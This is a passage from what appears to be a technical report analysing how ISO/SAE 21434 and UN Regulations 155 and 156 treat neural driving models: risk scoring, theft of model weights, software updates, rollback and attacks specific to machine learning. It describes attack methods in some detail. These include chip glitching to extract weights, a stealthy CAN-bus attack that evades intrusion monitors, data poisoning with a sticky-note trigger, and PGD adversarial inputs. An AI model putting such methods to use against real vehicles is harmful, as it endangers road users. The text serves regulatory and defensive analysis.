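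Theft can still lead to a damage scenario, a crash, if the thief uses the copy to design a sign that the model misreads. The confidentiality of the weights therefore belongs in the analysis. The analyst may well rate this attack as less feasible than theft alone, because the thief has to extract the model, find a sign that works and put it up.

The manufacturer can also count its own loss. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), analysts may add categories to the standard's four if they justify them, and lost intellectual property could be one. Bühl, in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, reads the standard as requiring ratings only for harm to road users and leaving them optional for harm to the manufacturer, suppliers or fleet operators. Bühl, who manages a TARA software product at the company itemis, advises rating these optional losses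 from the start.

The headlamp example gives some support to this wider approach. Bühl points out that it marks both the confidentiality and the integrity of an ECU's firmware as worth protecting. Bühl treats these as separate assets because altered firmware endangers people on the road, while leaked firmware exposes the manufacturer's know-how. If leaked headlamp firmware belongs in a TARA, leaked driving-model weights surely do too. But this is only an example in an annex, and it fits poorly with a definition of damage that mentions only road users.

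So the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 do not clearly make a model an asset just because it could be stolen, though a manufacturer may treat it as one. R155 is broader, because its definition of a threat, in the text on EUR-Lex, includes harm to an organisation, and row 19.1 of Annex 5 covers the extraction of proprietary software. A manufacturer that looked only for harm to road users could follow ISO/SAE 21434 correctly and still have an incomplete R155 assessment.

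More likely, the manufacturer would include row 19.1, rate the theft's harm to road users as negligible, and give it a risk value of 1. Every value in the negligible row of the matrix is 1, so the score would be the same even if anyone could copy the weights in five minutes. The manufacturer could then use this seemingly sound calculation to argue that the risk needs no mitigation.

The standard also excludes copies of the model in prototypes and in systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, although manufacturers may take servers into account. It therefore doesn't cover a test car carrying next year's driving model or the computing cluster that trained that model. It does cover service parts, including a replacement driving computer that arrives with the weights already installed.

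### Scoring three attacks

The standard offers three ways to rate the feasibility of an attack, according to *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which applies one of them to attacks on car cameras. The simplest considers only how far away the attacker can be, and Marques and colleagues explain that a greater distance gets a higher rating. This works badly for a driving model, because removing the computer from the car counts as a close-range attack and gets a low rating, even though the owner can do it at any time.

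A more detailed approach measures "attack potential", the effort that an attack requires. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst adds up points for five factors:

attack potential = elapsed time + expertise + knowledge + window of opportunity + equipment

More points mean a harder attack. These are the example values that matter here:

| Factor | Points |
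|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, confidential 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke tools 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

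The points for time, window and equipment are from the standard's Annex G, as reported in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). The rest are from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) and a risk assessment by ud din and Ahmed (2026) in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*. The sources differ on one value, as the 2023 paper gives 10 points, not 17, for an attack that takes up to six months.

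Suppose every car of one model carries the same encrypted weights and decrypts them with the same key. The inputs to the three ratings below are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

In the first extraction, a team of specialists buys a car and removes its computer. They spend four months finding a way to bypass the start-up checks by disturbing the chip, and then obtain the key. They have unlimited access to the car but no inside information. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* classifies glitchers, the tools for disturbing a chip, as specialised equipment.

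Later, someone publishes the key and a program that decrypts the weights. A competent engineer can now copy the model within a week using a laptop and a debug probe, both of which count as standard equipment.

In the third attack, an expert replaces the weights in one car that belongs to someone else. The expert already knows a way around the signature check, spends up to a month preparing the altered weights, and then needs a few hours alone with the car.

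| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 29 | Very low |
| Extraction with a public key and tool | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Replacing the weights in one car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium |

For the impact, assume that theft alone does negligible harm to road users but severe financial harm to the company. Replaced weights could kill someone, so the impact on road users is severe. The company would face an investigation and a claim for damages over one car, which is moderate. The matrix then gives these risk values:

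| Attack | Risk to road users | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 1 | 2 |
| Extraction with a public key and tool | 1 | 5 |
| Replacing the weights in one car | 4 | 2 |

A manufacturer that considers only the road-user column has good reason to protect the weights against alteration but almost no reason to keep them secret. If it also includes its own losses, the risk value for extraction rises from 2 to 5 as soon as the key is published, even though the car has not changed.

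Small changes to the inputs can change the rating. With the 2023 paper's 10 points for six months' work, the first extraction would total 22, which makes its feasibility low and the company's risk 3. Replacing the weights in one's own car would total 14, one point above the range for high feasibility. If someone sold a kit that let a layman replace the weights in a day, the total for another person's car would fall to 8 and the risk to road users would rise to 5.

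### What the scores miss

A feasibility rating describes how hard it is to carry out an attack once. That suits tampering by hand, which an attacker has to repeat for each car, but not copying, where one success is enough. If n teams try independently over the life of the car, and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that the model leaks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 teams each have an independent 1% chance of stealing the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A hundred tampering attempts with the same odds would produce one altered car on average. These invented numbers illustrate why a "very low" rating for each attempt offers little reassurance when a million cars share one secret for fifteen years.

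The ratings also rise too late. The first extraction may do most of the damage to the company, yet its risk value is only 2. By the time a public tool raises the value to 5, the weights have probably already leaked. A manufacturer could avoid this by assuming from the start that somebody will eventually publish a tool, and rating the theft accordingly.

Under the ordinary procedure, analysts rate the time and expertise an attack needs against what experts know at the time of the rating. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, changes in expert knowledge move the combined points for time and expertise by up to 16. The bands for high, medium and low feasibility are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so one publication can turn a low rating into a high one.

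Someone therefore has to redo the rating when news of an attack appears. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard is not explicit about how. The standard applies the TARA during the concept phase and mentions only in a side note that analysts can update threat scenarios later. The paper proposes a continuous process in which each new vulnerability prompts a check of the known attack paths. If the vulnerability fits none of them, the original analysis overlooked a threat.

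#### Who is attacking, and from where?

According to UL, a safety testing company, ISO/SAE 21434 also ignores the intruder's motivation and considers only whether an attack is technically possible. There is a reasonable case for this, since motives are hard to measure and easy to underestimate. But a model that was expensive to train will attract more and better-funded attackers than a headlamp's firmware, yet its value affects the score only if the manufacturer counts its own loss as an impact.

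ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, so a car's owner can be both an attacker and a protected road user. But elsewhere it describes the adversaries in an analysis as having "malicious intent", which a curious owner or a crash investigator may not have. A careful analyst would include them anyway, because a thief could use any method they published.

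The level of the analysis may determine whether the analyst considers an attacker who has the computer on a workbench. Yang and colleagues explain that a TARA of the whole vehicle assumes attackers cannot directly reach its internal parts. A TARA of a single function covers details such as a debug port on a particular chip. A manufacturer needs the more detailed kind for a driving model, since the most obvious way to copy the weights starts with opening the computer's case. Grimm and colleagues note that the standard does not specify which levels to analyse.

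#### Would two analysts agree?

Different analysts probably would not always give the same attack the same risk rating. Grimm and colleagues, drawing on their own industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, list consistency within and between companies as an open problem. Most companies use their own adaptation of the method. Marques and colleagues rated the standard's headlamp forgery example using a different way of calculating feasibility and got a risk of 3 instead of the standard's 4.

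Bühl considers the impact rating the most subjective part of the analysis. People who disagree about feasibility can check whether they differ on the time, expertise or equipment required, but they have nothing similar to compare when they disagree about harm. Bühl also warns that if one analyst counts only harm to road users and another adds a fleet operator's losses, their scores can't be compared, and nobody is likely to notice because each analysis looks consistent by itself. The same would happen if one carmaker counted the theft of its model as a loss and another did not.

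Software can help with some of this. Yang and colleagues blame subjective assumptions and inattention to detail for many gaps in manual analyses, and they built DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses large language models to construct attack paths and rate them. In four automotive projects, it found 11 attack paths that penetration testers then confirmed and the companies fixed. It has generated more than 8,200 diagrams of possible attacks, and companies including Xiaomi use it. Such a tool could well find a route to the weights that an analyst missed. People would still have to decide whether the manufacturer's loss should count, because that is a choice about what to measure.

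#### Equal scores, unequal detection

A feasibility rating also leaves out whether anyone would notice the attack. In November 2026, Ud din and Ahmed demonstrated an attack that is hard to notice on a simulated lane-keeping system, which steers using measurements of the car's position in its lane. Their attacker has access to the CAN bus and sits between the position sensor and the ECU. The attacker records normal traffic and fits a statistical model that predicts each position from earlier positions, the steering command and the car's rate of turn. During the attack, the attacker sends the ECU those predictions plus a small error that grows gradually. The reported position looks normal while the controller steers the car out of its lane.

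During a 12-second lane change, the car strayed about 1.25 metres from its intended path, more than the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane. It was outside the lane for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. Seven intrusion monitors, five of them based on machine learning, had alarm thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. None flagged more than 2.4% of the measurements during the attack.

The researchers then compared this with cruder attacks and with a stealthy attack that relied on confidential design data.

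| Attack | Points | Ordinary risk value | Highest alarm rate | Risk value adjusted for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, public knowledge only | 8 | 5 | 2.4% | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 21 | 3 | 2.2% | 2.96 |
| Blocking the measurements | 1 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sending random values | 1 | 5 | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| Replaying old measurements | 8 | 5 | 79.2% | 1.83 |
| Repeating the last value | 1 | 5 | 66.2% | 2.35 |

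Five of the six attacks have the same ordinary risk value, although the monitors almost always miss one of them and almost always catch two others. The last column uses the researchers' own extension of the standard's formula:

R = 1 + I × F × E

Here E is the share of attacked measurements that the best monitor fails to flag.

The simulation was modest, modelling a 380 kg electric vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and averaging each result over three runs. The criticism of the scoring does not depend on those details, because none of the five factors concerns detection. The proposed correction is more doubtful, because its formula treats an attack as one-third undetected if the monitor flags 66% of measurements. The system takes a measurement every millisecond, so such a monitor would raise an alarm almost at once. An alarm also prevents harm only if the car or driver responds in time.

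A detection term would lower the score for some tampering with a driving model, since a car can check its weights file at every start. It would not change the score for copying the model on a workbench, because E would be 1.

### The next versions of the standard

ISO and SAE are preparing a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, that could affect how well a model is protected. It covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which specify how rigorously engineers should work, and targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which specifies how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place.

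Cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) already appear in an annex to the 2021 standard. Lightman (2025), who co-chairs the project group, reports in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the draft supplement reduces them to three, called basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can mean more activities, deeper testing, more formal methods and reviewers who are more independent. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a proposed scheme for reviewer independence. The lowest level requires no cybersecurity assessment, the middle level requires an assessor from outside the team, and the highest requires one who is independent of the department's management and budget.

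Analysts set the CAL for each security goal from its impact and its attack vector, meaning how an attacker would reach the target. They leave out the full feasibility score because, as Lightman explains, risk can change over time and the level should rest on stable factors. Publishing a key would therefore not change the CAL. But a goal of keeping the weights secret might get a low CAL from the start if the analyst considered only harm to road users and assumed that the attacker needed physical access.

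The driving computer would probably get a high CAL anyway. Wooderson explains that engineers develop each component to the highest CAL of any requirement assigned to it. A computer that steers the car will have demanding safety-related requirements. The model's weights would benefit from the more rigorous process, but rigor does not guarantee strong protection, because a team can thoroughly test an access control that is weak.

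TAF directly specifies how strong the protections must be. In Lightman's example, a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker sets a target of "TAF 1" for the component's communication path, which means the protections must reduce attack feasibility to medium. The supplier chooses how to do this, and the carmaker does not have to reveal the design of the rest of the system.

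A carmaker could set a similar target for a driving model, such as very low feasibility for reading the weights from a computer removed from the car. This would be a measurable requirement, which R155's rule on access control lacks. But TAF appears only in an informative annex of the draft, so nobody has to use it. A target would also need to specify how long it applies, since the extraction in the worked example scored 29 points before the key became public and 4 afterwards.

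The supplement is late. Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a draft dated July 2026. In late November the supplement was still at the approval stage, according to *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles* from BSI (the British Standards Institution, not the German cybersecurity agency). Once published, the supplement will be valid for three years and can be extended once for another three.

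A companion document, ISO/SAE TR 8477, came out in Britain on 25 November 2026. It gives guidance on checking that protections meet their specification (verification) and that the security goals are adequate and achieved (validation). Wooderson describes ISO/SAE 21434's existing requirements for these checks as "very high-level". The new document is only guidance, so it does not oblige a manufacturer to test whether an expert can extract the weights.

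A second edition of the standard itself is unlikely before 2029. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work to begin in 2026 and take more than three years. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the joint working group, says the plans include at least two worked TARA examples, guidance for suppliers doing their own analyses, and merging TR 8477 into the main text. The scope will not change, and external systems will stay outside it. The list of planned changes does not include counting a manufacturer's own losses.

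None of these presentations by Lightman, Wooderson and Krzeszewski mentions AI, which the standards bodies are handling in separate projects. BSI, the British standards body, lists a specification on road vehicles and AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, and a two-part successor at the proposal stage. A worked example on stolen model weights for the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 would have to be proposed to the cybersecurity group.

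## How does UN Regulation No. 156 control changes to a model after sale?

R156 requires a manufacturer to treat a retrained driving model like any other software update. The manufacturer has to assess whether the new version affects the car's approvals, keep a record of it, and protect it against forgery and alteration on its way to the car. The manufacturer does not have to keep the update secret. R156 is unclear about whether a car must refuse an older, genuine version that has a known flaw.

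### Are new weights a software update?

Suppose a carmaker finds that its perception network often misses cyclists at dusk. Its engineers retrain the network on more evening footage, which produces a new file of weights but leaves the network's structure and the surrounding code unchanged.

R155 does not define software, but R156 does. In the text that Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, software is the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction". Here that part includes both the weights, which are digital data, and the code that runs them, so the new file changes the software even though every instruction is the same. A manufacturer might object that weights alone fall outside the definition because they contain no instructions, but the definition applies to the weights and code together.

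R156 defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change of configuration parameters. A package containing only new weights fits this definition whether or not weights count as configuration parameters. Although the definitions apply only within R156, they support the argument that weights are also software under R155, because the two regulations took effect in the same month and cover the same computers.

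In 2021 Russia's expert proposed that GRVA treat AI as software, and therefore as a design feature that needs no design rules of its own, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). This was only one delegation's view, but R156's definition of software also covers a model's weights.

#### Could a car learn by itself?

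A car could in principle change its driving model's weights as it drives, without an update from the manufacturer. This is called online learning. According to the UN working document on AI in vehicles that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems do not learn this way, and any retraining produces a new version for release under R156. GlobalAutoRegs also records that France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and that an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in cars.

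R156 does not ban cars that learn by themselves, but its record-keeping rules would make them very hard to approve. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version of a type-approved system and its "integrity validation data". This usually means a hash, a short number calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. If 100,000 cars each adjusted their own weights, they would soon have 100,000 different hashes, none matching the manufacturer's records.

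### The certificate and the vehicle approval

As with R155, the manufacturer must have its management system certified before it can get approval for a vehicle type. Under R156, this is the software update management system (SUMS). The application works the same way, and the certificate also lasts at most three years.

R156 is more lenient than R155 when a manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. An authority *may* withdraw a SUMS certificate, whereas R155 obliges it to withdraw a cybersecurity certificate. Under R156, existing vehicle approvals also remain valid when a SUMS certificate expires.

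The application form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to supply documents describing how the update process for the vehicle type will be secure. The approval authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. They may test only a sample of the measures, and the regulation does not specify which attacks to try.

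Countries must accept each other's vehicle approvals, but it is less settled whether they must also accept each other's management-system certificates. Several delegations at GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). In March 2026, after a case in which two authorities had split the work, Germany proposed that the authority approving the vehicle should also issue the certificate for the software update management system (SUMS). The UK replied that a SUMS covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would greatly affect companies that use several authorities, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

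The Vehicle Certification Agency calls ISO 24089, a standard on software update engineering published in 2023, the closest applicable standard to R156. *UN Regulation 156* (Zastrow, 2021), a presentation from the carmaker Stellantis, shows that ISO 24089 and ISO/SAE 21434 come from different ISO working groups. In March 2025 WP.29 added a mapping between R156's requirements and ISO 24089 to its official interpretation of the regulation. The interpretation is guidance, so a manufacturer may show in some other way that its processes are sound.

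R156 covers only vehicles that permit software updates. In the EU, it has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose manufacturers send registered cars updates that affect their type-approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to new types more generally. Since July 2026 it has also applied to all new complete vehicles that receive such updates, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Great Britain made it compulsory for new types in June 2026. An older car whose type never needed R156 approval can still receive a retrained model, but the regulation's requirements for vehicle types do not apply to it.

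### From retraining to the road

The carmaker now has its new weights and wants to send them to cars that customers already own. The table shows what R156 requires at each step and what it leaves to the engineers. One step involves an RXSWIN, an identification number for the software relevant to a car's approval under a particular regulation. The regulation's number replaces the "X", so the RXSWIN for steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79, is R79SWIN.

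| Step | Legal duty under R156 | Left to engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the change | Identify and record any effect on type-approved systems, and on other systems needed for safe driving | Which road scenes to test, and how many |
| Seek approval if needed | Record whether the manufacturer sought approval for the update | How many changes to combine in one application |
| Record the version | Store software versions and integrity data from before and after | Which hash function to use |
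| Update the RXSWIN | Change it if the update leads to an extended or new approval | How to format the number |
| Select the cars | List them, and confirm that their last known hardware and software are compatible | Whether to start with a few cars |
| Protect the package | Reasonably prevent manipulation and invalid updates | Digital signatures, key storage and encryption |
| Install | Ensure that the car has enough power and is in a safe state for the update | Writing the new model to spare memory while the old one runs |
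| Recover from failure | Restore the previous version or put the car in a safe state | Keeping the old file until the new one has started properly |
| Inform the user | Make information available before and after installation | How to word it |

R156 never mentions digital signatures, so signing the package is engineering practice rather than an explicit requirement. Without signatures, though, a manufacturer would struggle to meet its duty to protect an update's authenticity, and an authority would probably ask for a good explanation. Voluntary standards such as Uptane give more specific guidance. Uptane lists the components a secure update system needs but lets each company choose its own technology.

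The compatibility check is especially important for a driving model because engineers compile the network for one kind of chip. If the carmaker changed its driving computer halfway through production, it needs two versions of the file and must know which version each car needs. If an update requires someone to recalibrate a camera afterwards, R156 allows it to proceed over the air only if a person with the right skill is present or in control of the process.

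The duties on installation and recovery apply only to over-the-air updates, so they don't cover the same model installed by cable at a garage. The recovery duty also covers only updates that fail or are interrupted. If the new model installs correctly but then makes the car brake for shadows, this duty does not require the old model to be restored.

Before an over-the-air update, the user must be able to find out its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long it will take and what will not work during the update. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. R156 does not require the manufacturer to ask for the user's consent. Our carmaker could easily announce that the new network detects cyclists better. If the network has become slightly worse at something else, that is arguably a change to a function too, but the carmaker can report it only if its tests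 have found it.

#### Does the new model need approval?

R156 requires the manufacturer to consider whether the existing test results still cover the car after an update. After an ordinary bug fix, engineers can point to the lines of code they changed and argue that everything else works as before. Retraining, however, can change every weight in the network, so a model retrained to detect cyclists at dusk might become worse at following lane markings at noon. The old test results are therefore weak evidence about the new model, and a careful manufacturer would repeat the tests.

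It is less clear whether the manufacturer must go back to the authority if the new model passes. GRVA believes that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under R156 before release. GlobalAutoRegs records that the expert from OICA, the international association of carmakers, agreed. But WP.29's considerations on AI, adopted in June 2024, are looser. They recommend that AI software updates not *significantly* modify certified functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). A manufacturer could argue that better detection of cyclists leaves the certified function unchanged.

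The text of R156 fits the looser view somewhat better. It requires an assessment of every update, but it requires a new RXSWIN only when a change to approval-relevant software leads to an extension, which plainly implies that some such changes do not. The manufacturer first judges whether a change needs an extension. The authority can ask to see the records later, but the new model may be in every car by then.

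When a change does need approval, the manufacturer usually seeks it under the regulation that governs the function. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), for example, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver supervises, and it has its own section on software identification. If retraining changes how such a system performs, the manufacturer would ask the authority to extend its R171 approval to the new version. The system's perception network may also supply the emergency braking system, which has its own regulation, so one new weights file can affect several approvals.

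#### Cars that are already registered

Type approval was originally a check on new vehicles, and it is poorly suited to cars that change after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN action plan from November 2025 notes that manufacturers need a way to show compliance later in a car's life, and proposes a numbering system for approvals that cover software updates.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would let a manufacturer apply for a new approval that distinguishes the software in registered cars from the software in new ones, without unnecessary repeat tests. It would also clarify that production does not count as "definitively discontinued" while the manufacturer is still getting extensions for updates to registered cars. This would help a carmaker that wants to retrain the driving model in a car it stopped building three years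 ago.

### What the RXSWIN can reveal

Anyone with a suitable reader can read the RXSWIN through a car's diagnostic port. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer must declare the relevant software versions to the authority and make those readable instead. For every RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of all relevant software, with versions and integrity data from before and after each update. The manufacturer must be able to give this register to authorities, including for recalls and periodic inspections.

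The RXSWIN is a label, so reading it does not verify the model. Someone could replace the weights and leave the RXSWIN unchanged. R156 requires manufacturers to protect updates, and to protect the RXSWINs and software version numbers on the car against unauthorised modification. It has no equivalent paragraph for the installed model, so protection against later tampering has to come mainly from R155.

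An inspector could detect the change by calculating the hash of the weights in the car and comparing it with the one in the register. R156 requires the manufacturer to have a process for checking that the software versions in a component match the RXSWIN. It does not require the car to calculate a hash for an inspector, and a modified file could carry a genuine version number. Investigators can rely on the hash in the register, but R156 does not guarantee them access to the file in the car.

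#### The 01 series of amendments

UNECE has revised the RXSWIN rules. The first proposal, in April 2024, would have made the numbers mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024). After more than a year of further drafts, WP.29 adopted the 01 series of amendments in November 2025, with 42 of the 43 parties present voting in favour and none against. GlobalAutoRegs says an amendment to another regulation from the same session took effect on 4 June 2026, so the 01 series probably did too.

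A manufacturer may have to change its SUMS to meet the 01 series, so the certificate must now specify which series it covers. In January 2026 GRVA approved a matching change to the forms for the original version of R156 and sent it to WP.29 for a vote in June. WP.29's June agenda also included a revised interpretation document with guidance on updates after registration.

The new rules could require more software identification numbers (RXSWINs) for each driving model. Under one 2026 interpretation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every regulation whose approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no updates to the system concerned. A perception network that supplies steering, emergency braking and lane-keeping would then involve at least three RXSWINs. The same document proposes removing the requirement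 to redeclare software versions after every change.

For software identification numbers (RXSWINs) to work, UNECE also has to amend the regulations for individual functions. The 2026 proposal on registered cars would do this for steering, braking, driver assistance, automated lane-keeping and several other functions. Manufacturers would have to tell technical services which hardware and software influence a system's performance, which would be hard to do honestly without mentioning the driving model. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the carmakers' association doubted in February 2026 that adding RXSWIN provisions to each regulation was worthwhile, and warned of circular references to R156.

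The proposal is still a draft. GRVA considered it in September 2026 and asked for a revised version as an official document at its next session. Later suggestions, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would remove a requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver-assistance systems comply with the 01 series of R156 or a later one. If UNECE accepts them, the two regulations covering these systems will not themselves require manufacturers to adopt the new version of R156.

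### Does the update have to be secret?

R156 requires protection for the "authenticity and integrity" of software updates. Authenticity means that the update comes from the manufacturer. The requirement does not cover confidentiality, which R156 mentions only for information that manufacturers give to authorities, such as how they protect the RXSWIN.

Regulation No. 156 does not seem to require manufacturers to keep updates secret. It requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent" their "compromise". The best argument for a duty of secrecy is that an update is compromised if a stranger has read it, but "compromise" most naturally means a loss of authenticity or integrity, since those are the properties the sentence protects. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy this requirement with a signed package that anyone can read.

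Suppose our carmaker sends its new perception network this way. Someone who intercepts the package gets the compiled network, including its weights, without opening a car or attacking a chip. If the package contains only the differences from the previous version, they also need a copy of that version. They can use the signature to confirm that the file is genuine, then run the network on a compatible chip, study it, or search for road signs that it misreads. But they cannot alter the weights and send them on to other cars, because the signature would no longer match.

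Attackers may also find weaknesses in cars that have not yet installed the update. They could run the old and new networks on the same images and look for disagreements to find scenes that the old one gets wrong. Software attackers already compare versions of ordinary programs to discover which flaw a patch repaired. With a driving model, they might find that the old version misses cyclists at dusk, a weakness still present in every car waiting for the update.

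Encrypting only the connection between the server and the car stops a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi network from reading the package, but the package is readable once it arrives, and an owner may be able to copy it from the car's storage. Encrypting the package itself also protects it after it arrives, provided that the owner cannot get the key. Tesla does this for the weights it sends to its Autopilot computers, which is more than R156 requires.

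R155 partly fills the gap, since its annex covers the interception of confidential data being sent to a vehicle and the extraction of proprietary software. But a manufacturer that considers the theft of its model's weights a negligible risk could argue that R155 does not require encryption either. None of the R156 amendments that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would add a duty to keep updates confidential.

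### Reinstalling an old model

Someone who wants a car to run a worse model may not need to forge one, because they can try to reinstall an older version that still has a genuine signature. This could be an attacker, or an owner who dislikes an update that made the driver assistance more cautious.

R156 does not mention this kind of rollback. It requires manufacturers to prevent "invalid updates" but does not define the term. An old model could count as invalid because an update, by definition, upgrades software to a new version. But a package with a genuine signature and unaltered contents could also be considered valid whatever its age. The first reading makes more sense for safety, since the rule would be of limited use if it allowed anyone to undo a safety fix, but a manufacturer that checks only signatures could defend the second.

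A complete ban on old versions would also prevent many manufacturers from restoring a car's previous software after a failed update, which R156 expressly allows. The car has to accept the old model if the new one fails to install, but reject it if someone later tries to load it through the diagnostic port.

Engineers usually block old versions of a model with a counter that stores the lowest version number the car will accept. The car raises the counter only after it has installed the new model and checked that it runs. Until then, it can return to the old model. Afterwards, it rejects the old file even though the signature is genuine. The counter must be in memory that an attacker cannot reset, or it provides little protection.

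The manufacturer might have a good reason to restore the earlier model, for instance if the retrained network brakes for shadows. It can put the old weights in a new package with a higher version number and sign that package. R156 treats this as another software update, so the manufacturer has to assess and record it as it did the update that installed the retrained network.

An inspector may not be able to detect an unauthorised rollback from the RXSWIN. If the retrained model did not need an extended approval, the manufacturer can keep the same RXSWIN for both versions. The inspector would then have to read the model's own version number or check its hash to tell them apart.

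## Which attacks on neural networks do the rules leave out?

Annex 5 of R155 has no row for any attack specific to machine learning. Four such attacks matter for a driving model: poisoning its training data, showing it adversarial inputs, using its outputs to build an imitation, and recovering its training data from the finished network. The existing rows cover poisoning fairly well and adversarial inputs in part, but they hardly cover imitation or the recovery of training data.

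A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". This plainly includes an attack that could cause a crash, but it may not include one that only costs the manufacturer money.

| Attack | Where the attacker works | Closest rows in Annex 5 | Would "any other relevant risk" include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | At the developer or a data supplier | 12.3, software manipulated before an update; 27.1, compromised supplies | Yes, because it can cause a crash |
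| Adversarial input | On the road | 32.1, manipulated sensor information; 16.3, interference with sensors | Yes, because it can cause a crash |
| Imitation | In a car the attacker owns | 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | Only if the manufacturer counts its own loss or expects someone to misuse the copy |
| Recovery of training data | At a desk, with a copy of the model | 7.2, unauthorised access to data; 19.2, the owner's private information | Probably, as harm to an individual |

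The rows come from UNECE's text, and the last column is an inference from it.

### Poisoned training data

Suppose the carmaker that retrained its network on evening footage bought some of that footage, with labels, from another company. Someone at that company adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them and labels each one as a speed limit sign. The network still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, because most of its examples are genuine, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit sign. The attacker can later put a note on a real stop sign to make the network misclassify it.

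BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, uses a similar example. It points out that the network works normally whenever the note is absent, which makes the manipulation hard to detect in testing. BSI considers poisoning more likely when developers use outside data or networks that someone else has trained.

An attacker can poison a driving model without touching a car. The manufacturer then signs the poisoned model and sends it to every customer, and it passes every signature check.

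Row 12.3 fits a poisoned model well, since it covers software manipulated before the update, even though the update process itself is intact. But UNECE pairs it with M16, secure update procedures, and a secure procedure would still deliver the poisoned model. Row 27.1 covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which describes a poisoned network from a supplier better than it describes a poisoned folder of images. Its mitigation, M23, requires good development practice, which, sensibly interpreted, would include checking the training data.

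R155's general duties are more useful here than its rows, because a manufacturer must manage supplier-related risks and a company that sells labelled images is a supplier. Wallace Ruiz (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, suggests that managing this risk could involve validating the data, keeping datasets under version control, verifying suppliers, and listing the models and data that went into a product. None of these measures appears in R155. GRVA's agenda for September 2025, *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), includes a proposal for guidance on assessing datasets for automated driving, but guidance would not add a requirement to R155.

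### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is the original image plus a small, carefully chosen change:

x′ = x + δ, where no value in δ is larger than ε

Here x is the image as a grid of numbers, δ is the change to each number, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any number. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which way to shift each pixel to increase the network's error. They shift every pixel slightly in that direction, reduce any change larger than ε to that limit, and repeat. Engineers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD). An attacker without the weights can run it on an imitation of the network and hope that the result also fools the original.

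On a road, the attacker has to make the change with paint or stickers. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues illustrate two attacks on a sign-recognition system in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the first attack, they altered an image containing two signs so that the system detected more than 100. In the second, a sticker-like pattern made the system read a "keep right" sign as "priority road".

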